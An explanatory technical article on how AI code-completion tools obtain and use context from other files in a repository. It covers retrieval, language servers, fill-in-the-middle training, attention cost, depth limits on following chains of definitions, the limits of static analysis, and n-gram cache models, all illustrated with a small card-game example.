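# Can code models use context from other files, and how does that limit AI code completion?

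## What non-local context is and how completion tools obtain it

Code completion is an editor feature that suggests the next piece of code as someone types. Older tools use static analysis, which works out facts about a program without running it. Newer tools use a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Both kinds of tool have to handle software that is spread over many files, where the correct next word in one file often depends on something in another.

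A small card game in Python might have a file, `deck.py`, that holds a class, which is a template for objects that bundles data with functions called methods.

```
import random

class Deck:
    def __init__(self, cards):
        self._cards = list(cards)

    def shuffle(self):
        random.shuffle(self._cards)

    def draw(self):
        return self._cards.pop()

    def remaining(self):
        return len(self._cards)
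```

A second file, `game.py`, uses it.

```
from deck import Deck

class Game:
    def __init__(self, cards):
        self.deck = Deck(cards)

    def play_turn(self):
        card = self.deck.
```

When the programmer types the last dot, an editor with static analysis lists the members `draw`, `remaining`, `shuffle`, and perhaps the private `_cards`. A language model that receives only `game.py` has no such list. It may well write `deal()`, because card games in its training data deal cards, or `pop()`, because that is how Python takes an item off a list. Both guesses are sensible, but either call would crash because `Deck` has neither method. The model can't determine the correct name from `game.py` because the line `def draw(self):` is in the other file.

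*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the much smaller SantaCoder, completing a piece of Java after a dot. The object before the dot belonged to `ServerNode.Builder`, a class from another file. The models used `host` and `port`, which are plausible for a server, but the class has neither, so the compiler rejects the code with a "symbol not found" error.

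### In-file, cross-file and non-local context

A repository is the folder of files that makes up one software project. The in-file context is the code before and after the cursor in the current file, and the cross-file context is the relevant code in the repository's other files. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) writes a completion task as $(X_l, X_r, Y, F)$, where $X_l$ is the code to the left of the cursor, $X_r$ is the code to its right, $Y$ is the correct completion, and $F$ is the set of other files. In the card game, $F$ contains `deck.py` and $Y$ is `draw()`. *CoCoMIC* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used both terms more narrowly, counting only the code before the cursor as in-file and only what the current file imports as cross-file. Current tools also send the model the code after the cursor, so the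 wider usage fits them better.

Non-local context is broader still. It covers everything outside the current file that determines what correct code looks like, including information that is not in any file a programmer wrote.

The most familiar non-local facts are function signatures, which specify the arguments a function takes, their order, and what it returns. One example in the CoCoMIC paper requires two such facts, because the correct line must pass an argument called `raw_tags` to the class `TagHandler`, and the argument's value comes from `list_tags`, a function in a different module of the same project. Type hierarchies can spread the facts across more files. If `Deck` inherited from a class `CardPile`, half its methods might be in a third file. Missing constants are easy to overlook because a model that never receives `HAND_SIZE = 5` can write a plausible but wrong value, such as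 7. Some classes also restrict the order of calls, for example by not allowing a file to be read after it is closed. Code that breaks such a rule often compiles but fails when it runs.

Project conventions are looser. A team may agree never to touch `_cards` from outside the class, but Python does not enforce this. Library versions matter because a method's name can change between releases, and a model that learned mostly from the old release will tend to write the old name. Build tools also generate some code. Agrawal and colleagues mention Project Lombok, which adds routine methods to Java classes, and Protocol Buffers, which turns a description of a data format into classes. Before the build, this code may not exist as text in the repository, so a search of the source files cannot find it.

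Popular libraries are a partial exception, because a model has usually seen them many times in training and can complete a call to one from memory. Ding and colleagues point out that code from the programmer's own project is likely to be new to the model, so the model depends on the context it receives at completion time.

### What the model receives

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word may be a single token, while a long name peculiar to one project may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tool picks one, appends it and repeats. The text the tool supplies before the model starts is the prompt. If the prompt is $x$ and the completion consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, then

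$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

There are only two places where `deck.py` can enter this formula. It can be part of $x$, or it can have shaped $P$ during training. (A tool can also interfere from outside by blocking tokens that would break a rule, which goes by the name of constrained decoding.)

The prompt has a maximum size, called the context window, which is measured in tokens. *CROSSCODEEVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested code models with limits of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The leading models of 2026 accept far more, but longer prompts still take more work to process, which matters when a programmer is waiting for a completion.

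Programmers mostly work in the middle of files, but plain next-token prediction uses only the text before the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle training lets a model use the text after the cursor too. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut half of their training documents at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moved the middle to the back and put a special marker token before each piece. The model still predicts tokens from left to right, but it has already processed the end by the time it reaches the middle. A completion tool sends the code before the cursor, the code after it, and the marker that opens the middle, and the model generates code until it produces a stop token. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with and without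 the rearrangement, and found no loss in ordinary left-to-right ability.

This helps a little in the card game example. If `play_turn` later calls `self.deck.remaining()`, that call shows that `remaining` exists but still gives no evidence for `draw`.

### How other files get into the prompt

The simplest source of non-local context is the editor's record of what the programmer has been looking at. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes the prompt used to generate suggestions in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The prompt contains recently viewed snippets of code, the current file, a record of recent edits, the line with the cursor, and an instruction to continue the developer's work. In the worked example, a programmer starts renaming a function's parameter from `fish` to `food`. A call to that function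 in a second file also uses the old name, and the model can propose correcting it because the programmer recently viewed the call, which put that snippet in the prompt. By the same logic, a programmer who opened `deck.py` a minute ago is more likely to be offered `draw()` than one who did not.

Retrieval means searching the project for code to add to the prompt. Ding and colleagues used a basic version for CROSSCODEEVAL. They cut the repository into blocks of ten lines and scored each block by the words it shared with the query, which was the last ten lines before the cursor. They then put the five best blocks in front of the current file as comments, up to 512 tokens. In `game.py`, the query contains the word `Deck`, so the block with the class definition has a good chance of being selected. Another kind of search compares vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and can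 match related code even where the wording differs. GitHub uses this for Copilot's chat and agent modes.

A tool can also search by the program's structure instead of its vocabulary. The finder that Ding and colleagues built for CoCoMIC maps a project's files, classes, functions and global variables as a graph. It starts from the import statements in the current file and collects everything within two links of them. It would reach the `Deck` class through the first link from the line `from deck import Deck`, and the class's methods through the second.

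### Type checkers and language servers

The member list in the opening example comes from a more extensive form of the same structural analysis. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and reports uses that do not fit. Because the code is unfinished, the editor's analysis builds a tree of the program with a placeholder where the text breaks off. It then connects each name to its declaration. In `game.py` it finds that `self.deck` gets its value from `Deck(cards)`, follows the import to `deck.py`, and collects the members of the class.

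A language server is a separate program that gives an editor these results on request. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* describes how the two communicate. When the programmer opens or changes a file, the editor notifies the server, which updates its analysis and returns any errors and warnings. When the programmer asks where a name is defined, the editor sends the server a file name and a position. In Microsoft's example, the request points to line 3, character 12 of `use.cpp`, and the reply gives a range of characters on line 0 of a different file, `provide.cpp`. The editor can therefore already get information from other files, but a language model can use that information only if someone connects the model to it.

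This analysis is fast. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* (2026) reports tests in Pharo, a programming environment whose default installation holds about 139,000 methods. Its ordinary completion engine took between 2 and 8 milliseconds to complete a method name, while developers expect an answer within about 100 milliseconds.

Static analysis is also fallible. Agrawal and colleagues note that editors analyse incomplete programs with rules of thumb, which can offer wrong members or leave out right ones. Python makes this worse because a function can accept a `deck` argument without declaring its type, and the analysis may then be unable to tell which members `deck` has. Even a perfect list only shows that `draw`, `remaining` and `shuffle` exist, and the programmer still has to choose among them. Lu and colleagues describe static analysis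 as effective for single tokens and weak at longer stretches of code. A language model, by contrast, is good at judging that a variable called `card` should receive a card, but unreliable about which method supplies one.

### Inline completion and coding agents

How much non-local context a tool can use depends on how quickly it must respond. Inline completion shows a suggestion at the cursor while the programmer types. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of developers wanted a completed statement within half a second, and 45% of users called poor suggestions the main problem with their current tools. GitHub faced this trade-off between speed and quality when it looked for a model to predict programmers' next edits. It found that larger models were accurate but too slow for the editor, while the smaller, faster ones predicted poorly, so it trained its own.

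Most Copilot responses appear in under 400 milliseconds, according to GitHub's product announcement *Copilot*. Under heavier load, with 16 clients sending requests at once, an intermediate version of Copilot's new model averaged 577 milliseconds for a full response in the configuration the Microsoft teams later chose. Response times this short leave time for only a quick search for context and one attempt at a completion.

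A coding agent is a model that works in many steps and can search files, run commands and edit code. In the card game example, an agent can open `deck.py`, write the line, run the tests and, if it got the name wrong, read the error message and try again. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can look up definitions and revise their work, but that they are far too slow for inline use. Editors now offer both agents and inline suggestions, and inline suggestions are still heavily used. Copilot's accounted for more than 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days, or roughly 7,800 a second, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026).

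### Three ways to fail

If the tool never put `deck.py` in the prompt and the model wrote `deal()`, the problem is missing context. Ding and colleagues give a clear example in which CodeGen-2B-mono, a Python model with 2 billion parameters, had to complete a test for a class called `CaseConverter`. Given only the current file, it called a method `convert_camel_to_snake`, a name it could have copied from the test function around the cursor. Once the prompt included the class, the same model wrote the correct `camel_to_snake`. Only the prompt had changed, so the missing class explains the error.

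A model may write `deal()` even when the prompt includes `deck.py`, which contains `def draw(self):`. This is ignored context, and sending more files will not fix it.

The last case, a cross-file reasoning failure, is subtler. The model writes `card = self.deck.draw()`, which calls the correct method from the correct file, and then adds `if card is None:` with some code to end the round. But `draw` takes a card with Python's `pop`, which raises an error on an empty list instead of returning `None`, so the game crashes when the deck is empty, the case the new code was supposed to handle.

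Missing context and ignored context both produce `deal()`, so it is often impossible to tell them apart from the output alone. One has to inspect the prompt, or run the model again with the file added or removed. In a case Wang and colleagues describe, the correct line was `get_by_id(order1.id)`, but a small model's most frequent answer was `get_by_id(1)`. The code after the cursor mentioned `order1.id`, but their prompts left out everything after the cursor. Without checking the prompt, one could easily mistake the wrong argument for bad reasoning.

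### How researchers score a completion

Exact match is the share of completions identical to what the original programmer wrote. Identifier match compares only names. Ding and colleagues compare the ordered list of identifiers in the completion with the list in the original. Agrawal and colleagues also use a narrower version that checks just the first name after the dot. Compilation rate is the share of completions that leave the project able to build. To measure it, Agrawal and colleagues put each generated method into its complete Java project and run a fresh build. Test pass rate is the share of completions that pass the project's or benchmark's automated tests, usually with one attempt per task.

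The measures give conflicting results. The table scores five completions of `card = self.deck.`, assuming the tests play a turn and check which card comes out. Python looks up method names only when a line runs, so compiling would accept all five. The table therefore uses a type checker instead of the compiler.

| Completion | Exact match | Identifier match | Type checker accepts | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
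| `draw()` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `draw(2)` | no | yes | no | no |
| `_cards.pop()` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `remaining()` | no | no | yes | no |
| `deal()` | no | no | no | no |

Exact match scores `_cards.pop()` as wrong, although that line currently does the same thing as `draw()`. Wang and colleagues defend the measure for single lines because one statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a whole function. That seems right, but it is also a reason to distrust exact match on anything longer. Many papers add edit similarity, which gives partial credit for near misses, though a method name that is slightly wrong crashes the program just as surely as one that is completely wrong. Identifier match overlooks wrong numbers and text values, such as the 2 in `draw(2)`. Compilation and type checks catch invented names but miss wrong behaviour, so `remaining()` passes and `card` ends up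 holding a count.

Tests come closest to measuring what a programmer cares about, but they need a project that runs, and they check only the cases their writers thought of. Code that uses `_cards.pop()` passes the tests, though a reviewer who cares about the team's conventions would reject it. The faulty `if card is None:` would also pass unless a test used an empty deck. Exact match on the single line would miss that bug too, because the line it checks, `card = self.deck.draw()`, is exactly what the original programmer wrote.

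## What the design of language models and of static analysis implies

If the prompt leaves out `deck.py`, a model has to guess the method's name. Probability alone limits how often it can guess correctly, so the limit applies to models of every size.

### How often a guess can succeed

Call the visible prompt $x$ and the correct completion $y$. Different projects can contain the same visible text and continue it differently, so let $P(y \mid x)$ be the share of those projects in which $y$ is correct. A model that always answers $g(x)$ is right with probability $P(g(x) \mid x)$, which cannot exceed the share of the most common continuation. Choosing at random among several answers doesn't help, since the result is an average of their shares and no average exceeds its largest member. Averaging over all the prompts a tool receives gives

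$$\text{expected accuracy} \le \sum_x P(x)\,\max_y P(y \mid x).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that among projects with the same visible `game.py`, the method is `draw` in 50% of cases, `deal` in 30% and `pop` in 20%. A model does best by always writing `draw`, which is right half the time. A thousand times as many parameters would not raise that limit. A model that instead wrote each method at its true frequency would be right only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time.

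If the tool adds some further context $z$, the ceiling becomes $\sum_{x,z} P(x,z)\max_y P(y \mid x,z)$. This is never lower than the ceiling without $z$, because a guesser could ignore $z$. A model's actual accuracy can still fall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, gave six small code models all the files of each project in random order, cut to fit the context window. Exact match rose for five, but for DeepSeekCoder-1.3B it dropped from 16.7% to 6.2%.

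A real prompt of several thousand tokens may be unique, so nobody can calculate $P(y \mid x)$ by counting the projects that share it. Instead, $P(y \mid x)$ has to mean the probability of $y$ given everything that can be inferred from the visible text. For example, an earlier call to `self.deck.draw()` in the same file would raise the 50% to nearly 100%. The formula also assumes a single right answer. If the tests would accept `_cards.pop()` as well, the argument still works with $P(y \mid x)$ replaced by the probability that the tests accept $y$.

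A model can complete calls to popular libraries from memory, which is consistent with the ceiling on accuracy. Every project that imports Python's `random` gets practically the same module, so the visible text is enough to determine the answer and the ceiling is close to 100%. Training on public code lets the model get near that ceiling. Differences between library versions can lower it. If 70% of projects use a release with one method name and 30% use a release with another, and nothing in the prompt shows which, the ceiling is 70%.

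A company can also train a model on its own repository. The ceiling above doesn't apply to such a model, because it assumes that one model serves all projects. Training on the repository in effect supplies `deck.py` in advance, but that information goes out of date as soon as someone renames `draw`.

### The cost of showing everything

Putting the whole repository in the prompt would remove most of the guesswork, but a large repository may not fit. A project of 500,000 lines, at about ten tokens a line, is 5 million tokens, and a context window of one million tokens would hold only a fifth of it.

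The work grows faster than the length. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention lets every token collect information from other tokens. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the token's query with the keys of the others and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well they match:

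$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

Loosely, this is how the position after `self.deck.` can find the tokens of `class Deck` and get information about its methods. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) counts the steps for $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers in each list. Comparing all queries with all keys and averaging the values each take time proportional to $n^2 d$.

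Comparing each of 5 million tokens with every token takes 25 trillion comparisons, or 12.5 trillion in the usual design, where each token uses only the text before it. Every layer repeats this in several parallel units called heads. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 32 million comparisons per head, about 390,000 times fewer. The rest of the model's work is proportional to length, so it is only 625 times smaller for the shorter prompt.

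Nobody has proved that attention must take this much computation. Duman Keles and colleagues showed that it must if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, even when an error of some fixed percentage is acceptable. The hypothesis concerned $k$-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most $k$ variables. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm for large $k$ is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derived further lower bounds from it. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so these results in their original form no longer establish lower bounds. But as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a false hypothesis can still have true consequences.

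That caution matters here because the attention proofs relied on an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors. The problem is to decide whether two lists of $n$ strings of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never both have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture that this takes roughly $n^2$ time remains open, according to Chukhin (2026) in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state Duman Keles and colleagues' bound assuming only that conjecture.

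Huang and Chen also give an algorithm that computes attention to any chosen accuracy in less than quadratic time when $d$ is small and fixed. Its running time for $n$ tokens grows roughly as $n^{2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)}$, which is nearly linear for $d = 2$ or $3$. Language models commonly use $d = 128$, which gives an exponent of about 1.97. At 5 million tokens, the algorithm would save less than 40% of the work, even before counting overheads that the formula omits. For code completion, it is still practical to assume that exact attention takes quadratic time.

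Prefix caching avoids repeating the work. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay the same when new text is added at the end. A server can keep them in memory and process only the new tokens. Adding 20 tokens to a stored prompt of 5 million takes about 100 million comparisons per head instead of 12.5 trillion. But the cache takes up a lot of memory. A model with 32 layers that stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 655 gigabytes for the whole project.

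After an edit, the server can't reuse its stored results for anything later in the prompt. Suppose `deck.py` sits one million tokens into the prompt and someone renames `draw`. The server must recompute the keys and values of the remaining 4 million tokens, even though their text is unchanged, because those keys and values may depend on the old name. It can reuse a fifth of the tokens but only 4% of the attention work, since later tokens have more text to compare with. Putting files that rarely change at the front and the current file at the end therefore reduces recomputation. But if a retrieval tool searches again at every cursor position and puts the new results in front of the current file, as in CROSSCODEEVAL, the server has to reprocess the current file each time the results change. In fill-in-the-middle prompts that put the code before the cursor ahead of the code after it, typing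 before the cursor also invalidates the stored results for the code after it.

A tool can also send less of each file. Zhang and colleagues kept the function headers in the other files but removed all function bodies and any code outside functions and classes. CodeGemma-7B's exact-match rate rose from 36.7% to 38.3%, presumably because more files fitted into its window of about 8,000 tokens. StarCoder2-7B's rate barely changed, from 31.5% to 31.3%. Their full method, which also ranked files and functions by relevance, cut prompts from over 50,000 tokens to around 8,000 while improving accuracy.

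The test cases were short Python completions, where a function's header is often enough to complete the call. For example, a model can write `self.deck.draw()` from the line `def draw(self):` alone. But only the body shows that `draw` raises an error on an empty deck, so if a tool strips function bodies, the model is more likely to write the faulty check `if card is None:`.

### Following a name through several definitions

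Suppose `Deck` inherits `draw` from `CardPile`. To complete `self.deck.`, a model has to trace `self.deck` to `Deck(cards)`, then to the class `Deck`, and then to `CardPile`. It can't look for `CardPile` until it has identified it as the parent of `Deck`. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the model can't simply run them all at once.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study this with a puzzle on strings of letters, the $k$-hop task. Take the string `baebcabebdea`. It ends in `a`, and the letter after the previous `a` is `b`, so the one-hop answer is `b`. For two hops, start from that `b`, go back to the `b` before it and take the next letter, which is `c`. Formally, for a string $X$,

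$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)),$$

and the answer for position $i$ is the letter at position $\text{find}^k(i)$, if there is one.

Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops. A transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each hop because it works on all positions at the same time. The early layers find every position's one-hop answer, which gives each position a pointer to an earlier place in the string. In the next layer, each position can read the pointer stored at that place, which takes it two hops back. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, to four and then eight. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen hops. Two layers are enough for one hop, and *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a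 single layer is not.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a logarithmic number of layers is also necessary, assuming a conjecture from parallel computing that is unrelated to $k$-SAT. The conjecture is that if a network of $N$ points is spread over many machines with little memory each, the machines need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell whether it forms one ring or two rings of half the size. The lower bound holds even if each position in the transformer can do any computation on its own data. The proof also assumes that the transformer is narrow compared with $k$, that it stores numbers with about $\log N$ bits, and that $k$ grows as a power of the text's length. A chain of three or four definitions in a long prompt is well outside these conditions, so the lower bound does not apply.

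Small trained models behaved much as the upper bound suggests. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on 100-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, models with five layers up to 8 hops, and models with six layers up to 16 hops.

By this measure, a model with 30 layers has far more depth than any chain of class definitions requires. But code is harder than the letter puzzle. The same method name may occur in dozens of classes, imports can rename things, and the layers that follow the chain also have to do all the other work of writing code. The order of files may matter too. If `card_pile.py` comes after `deck.py` in the prompt, the tokens of `class Deck(CardPile)` cannot hold a pointer to the later definition, and the model has to make the connection in some other way. Zhang and colleagues found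 that arranging files by their imports worked better than random order, with CodeGemma-7B's score rising from 36.7% to 39.3%. However, they cut long prompts from the front, so the ordering may also have determined which files stayed in the prompt.

Writing out intermediate reasoning steps eases the limit. A model that first writes "`deck` is a `Deck`, `Deck` inherits from `CardPile`" turns a three-step search into a series of single lookups, each starting from text it has just written. For one-layer transformers, Sanford and colleagues prove that about $k$ such intermediate tokens are enough, and that a model with fewer would have to be very large. They leave the question open for deeper models. A coding agent has time to write these steps, but an inline tool that must answer within a few hundred milliseconds has very little.

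Some designs that need less computation can't use the doubling trick. Sanford and colleagues consider recurrent models, which read text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size, and two approximations of attention called Performer and Longformer. They prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that all of these need at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops unless they are much larger. But a recurrent model with 30 layers meets this minimum for any chain of up to 30 hops, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail on ordinary code.

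### What static analysis cannot decide

An editor's analysis can cover a project of any size without fitting it into a context window, but it has other limits. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does when it runs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether that program has it.

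```
deck = Deck(cards)
if input("House rules? ") == "yes":
    run(program)
    deck = Stack(cards)
card = deck.
```

Here `run` executes some other program. If that program never finishes, only a `Deck` can reach the last line. If it finishes, a `Stack` can too. An analyser that always worked out exactly which classes can reach the last line would therefore also work out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

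Practical analysers approximate by usually assuming that both branches can finish, so they record that `deck` may be a `Deck` or a `Stack`. If the editor then lists every method that either class has, it may suggest calls that crash, but if it lists only the methods they share, it may leave out the one the programmer wants. An extra entry in a menu does little harm, because the programmer can skip it. A missing entry is worse in constrained decoding, because it blocks the right answer even if the model gives it a high probability.

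Much ordinary code is easy to analyse, especially in languages that make programmers declare types. If a Python function such as `play(deck)` declares none, an analyser can check what calls to `play` pass, but those calls may not have been written yet. The function also accepts any object with the methods it uses, whatever the object's class.

Reflection, in which a program inspects or changes its own structure while it runs, is harder still. A game might contain the line `getattr(deck, action)()`, which calls the method whose name is stored in `action`. If `action` comes from a settings file, the source code doesn't determine which method that is. A program can also add methods to `Deck` from a list of names when it starts, so `deck.draw()` works even though no file contains `def draw`. A language model with the settings file in its prompt might do better here than the analyser, because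 the prompt contains the names.

Unfinished code is also harder to analyse. A missing bracket can make the next method look like part of the current expression, and the analyser must infer where the expression was meant to end. Programmers also often write a call such as `self.deck.deal()` before they add `deal` to the class, and a type checker would reject that name even though it is the one they intend to use.

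Even a perfect list of members can leave more than one plausible method. Suppose that in 10% of the invented projects, the class has both `draw` and `deal`, and `draw` is correct in 60% of those. In the other 90%, the class has only one of the three candidate names. A model that receives the list can get that 90% right, plus another 6% of all projects by always choosing `draw` when both names are present, so the list raises the maximum accuracy from 50% to 96%. Getting the remaining 4% right would take evidence of what the programmer wants, such as a comment or a variable name, which the type checker doesn't use.

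### What experiments have to settle

Hiding a project's other files should therefore cause the most errors in names that only the project defines, and few in calls to well-known libraries. A larger model should not recover the hidden names. If it does, either the visible file contained clues that smaller models missed, or the project was in the training data. Lists of valid members should remove most invented names but leave mistakes like `remaining()`, so they should raise compilation rates more than exact-match rates. Without intermediate steps, models should make more errors as chains of definitions get longer.

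The 50%, 30% and 20% in the card game were invented, so they don't show how large these effects are. Only measurements of real code can show how often a visible file doesn't determine the next name. The proofs about depth show that suitable parameter settings exist for a transformer, but ordinary training may not find them, particularly if it favours nearby text.

Experimental results can be ambiguous as well. When Zhang and colleagues gave CodeGemma-7B the files that the current file imports directly, exact match rose from 30.6% to 34.7%. Adding the files that those files import, and so on for three more levels, gained only another 1.5 points. Perhaps few of the test lines depended on distant definitions, or the model couldn't follow the longer chains of imports. Some of the extra files may also not have fit in the model's context window.

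## How often real code and real completion requests depend on other files

Researchers began measuring how predictable code is years before large language models existed. Their early tools were purely statistical and did not use information about types or classes. The results show how much of a file's content repeats the files around it.

### Predicting code by counting

An n-gram model counts sequences of $n$ tokens in a collection of code and turns the counts into probabilities. A token here is a whole name or symbol. With $n = 3$, the model looks only at the last two tokens:

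$$p(a_3 \mid a_1 a_2) = \frac{\text{count}(a_1 a_2 a_3)}{\text{count}(a_1 a_2)}.$$

Suppose a collection of card games contains `deck.` 200 times, followed by `deal` 100 times, `shuffle` 60 times and `draw` 40 times. The model then gives `deal` a probability of 50%, `shuffle` 30% and `draw` 20%. If it has never seen the two preceding tokens together, it falls back on shorter sequences.

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained n-gram models on ten Java projects and on English prose. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token over a text of $N$ tokens:

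$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(a_i \mid \text{preceding tokens}).$$

A score of 3 bits means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Java scored between 3 and 4 bits. English stayed near 8 bits, which corresponds to about 250 equally likely tokens.

Some of that difference comes from Java's rigid syntax, so Hindle and colleagues also trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's. Some of this advantage may come from repetition within files rather than across them, because they split the projects by lines, so parts of one file could be in both the training and the test data.

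Their completion experiment is cleaner because it held out whole files. For each of five projects, they set aside 40 files, trained a three-token model on the rest, and merged its suggestions with those of Eclipse, a Java editor that relies mainly on type information. For names and keywords of up to six characters, the merged list contained 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse's own. For longer ones, the gain was 3% to 16%. About half of the model's correct suggestions were not Java keywords, and they call these project-specific. That label is too broad, since their examples include `println` and `toString`, which come with Java and could be learned from any project.

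### Adding a cache

In 2014 Zhaopeng Tu, Zhendong Su and Premkumar Devanbu added a cache, a second n-gram model that counts only nearby code. Van Dam (2024), in *Black-box context-aware code completion*, gives their rule for mixing the two:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{global}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{cache}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + h}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of times the preceding tokens appear in the cache, and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how quickly the cache's weight grows with $h$.

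Say the cache has seen `deck.` four times, followed by `draw` three times and `shuffle` once, and let $\gamma = 1$. Then $\lambda = 1/5$, and the three probabilities are

- `draw`: $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.64$
- `shuffle`: $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.26$
- `deal`: $0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.10$

Four earlier uses are enough to move `draw` from last place to first. But this kind of cache usually covers only the current file. If `game.py` has not used `deck.` before, $h$ is 0, $\lambda$ is 1, and the model goes back to suggesting `deal`.

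*Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* (Hellendoorn and Devanbu, 2017) extended the cache to other files. Its nested model keeps separate counts for the public training code, for each folder on the path from the top of the project down to the current file, and for the file itself. The model starts with the most general counts and averages in each more local set in turn, so the nearest code gets the most weight. In the paper's example, a programmer has typed `customer.` in a billing file. Counts from neighbouring folders give `ship` a probability of 60% and `bill` 39%, while counts from the current file give `bill` 99%. The average is 69% for `bill` and 30% for `ship`. The model then blends in predictions from shorter sequences.

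One test gave the model every file in a project except the one it had to predict. The flat version in the table below had the same files but pooled all its training code into one set of counts. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Without current-file cache | With current-file cache |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.30 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Nested | 2.94 bits | 2.23 bits |

The nested model without a cache did better than the flat model with one. Hellendoorn and Devanbu conclude that nearby files are almost as useful as the current file. Nesting still removed about one bit when the model already had a cache, so the two sources overlap only partly. However, the test used finished projects, so the model could learn from files that the programmers wrote later. The full nested model scored 2.57 bits when it processed the files one at a time and learned only from those it had already processed.

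Ranking names by where they are defined improves completion even without statistics. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* reports a test on existing calls in 219 packages. The Pharo engine ranked names from the current package and the packages it uses ahead of all others. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average score when a suggestion list gets 1 point if the right answer is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. With three letters typed, it rose from 0.20 to 0.44 for class names and from 0.10 to 0.41 for method names.

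Hellendoorn and Devanbu also compared their model with LSTMs, a type of neural network common before transformers. When both could keep learning from the test projects, the nested cache model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 81.8%, against 63.8% for the best LSTM. Most of that gap arose because the LSTMs had a fixed vocabulary of about 74,000 words and could not produce names outside it. When the scoring gave credit for predicting "unknown word", the scores were 86.2% and 82.0%. Current models build names out of shorter tokens, so they can produce names that were not in their training data, and models based on counting word sequences have lost their main advantage.

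### Combining project counts with a language model

Van Dam tested whether token counts from a project still help a transformer. The transformer, CodeGen-350M-mono, is a Python model with 350 million parameters, and it received only the current file. For each test case, van Dam trained a three-token model on the project's other files and the code before the cursor, then mixed its probabilities with CodeGen's. The test lines came from Long Code Arena, a benchmark that marks the lines where other code in the project could help.

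CodeGen alone completed 42.11% of the lines correctly. Adding the n-gram model with a fixed weight of 0.4 lowered this to 41.05%, while using the weighting rule from 2014 left it at 42.11%. Choosing the best weight for each token with knowledge of the answer raised it only to 44.21%. Van Dam concludes that modern language models capture local repetition better from the current file than n-gram models do from the whole project.

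The n-gram model did slightly better when van Dam used it only for names, with the first token of each name already in place. CodeGen alone got 75.90% right. Mixing the two models raised this to 77.11%, and restricting CodeGen to the n-gram model's 19 most likely tokens as well raised it to 78.31%. The extra computation took about 30 of the 732 milliseconds.

The differences are very small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 95 lines and 83 names, so the best result would be a gain of two correct names. Ideal settings for each token would have raised the score to 84.34%, a gain of seven names, so the project counts could have corrected at most about a third of CodeGen's 20 errors on names.

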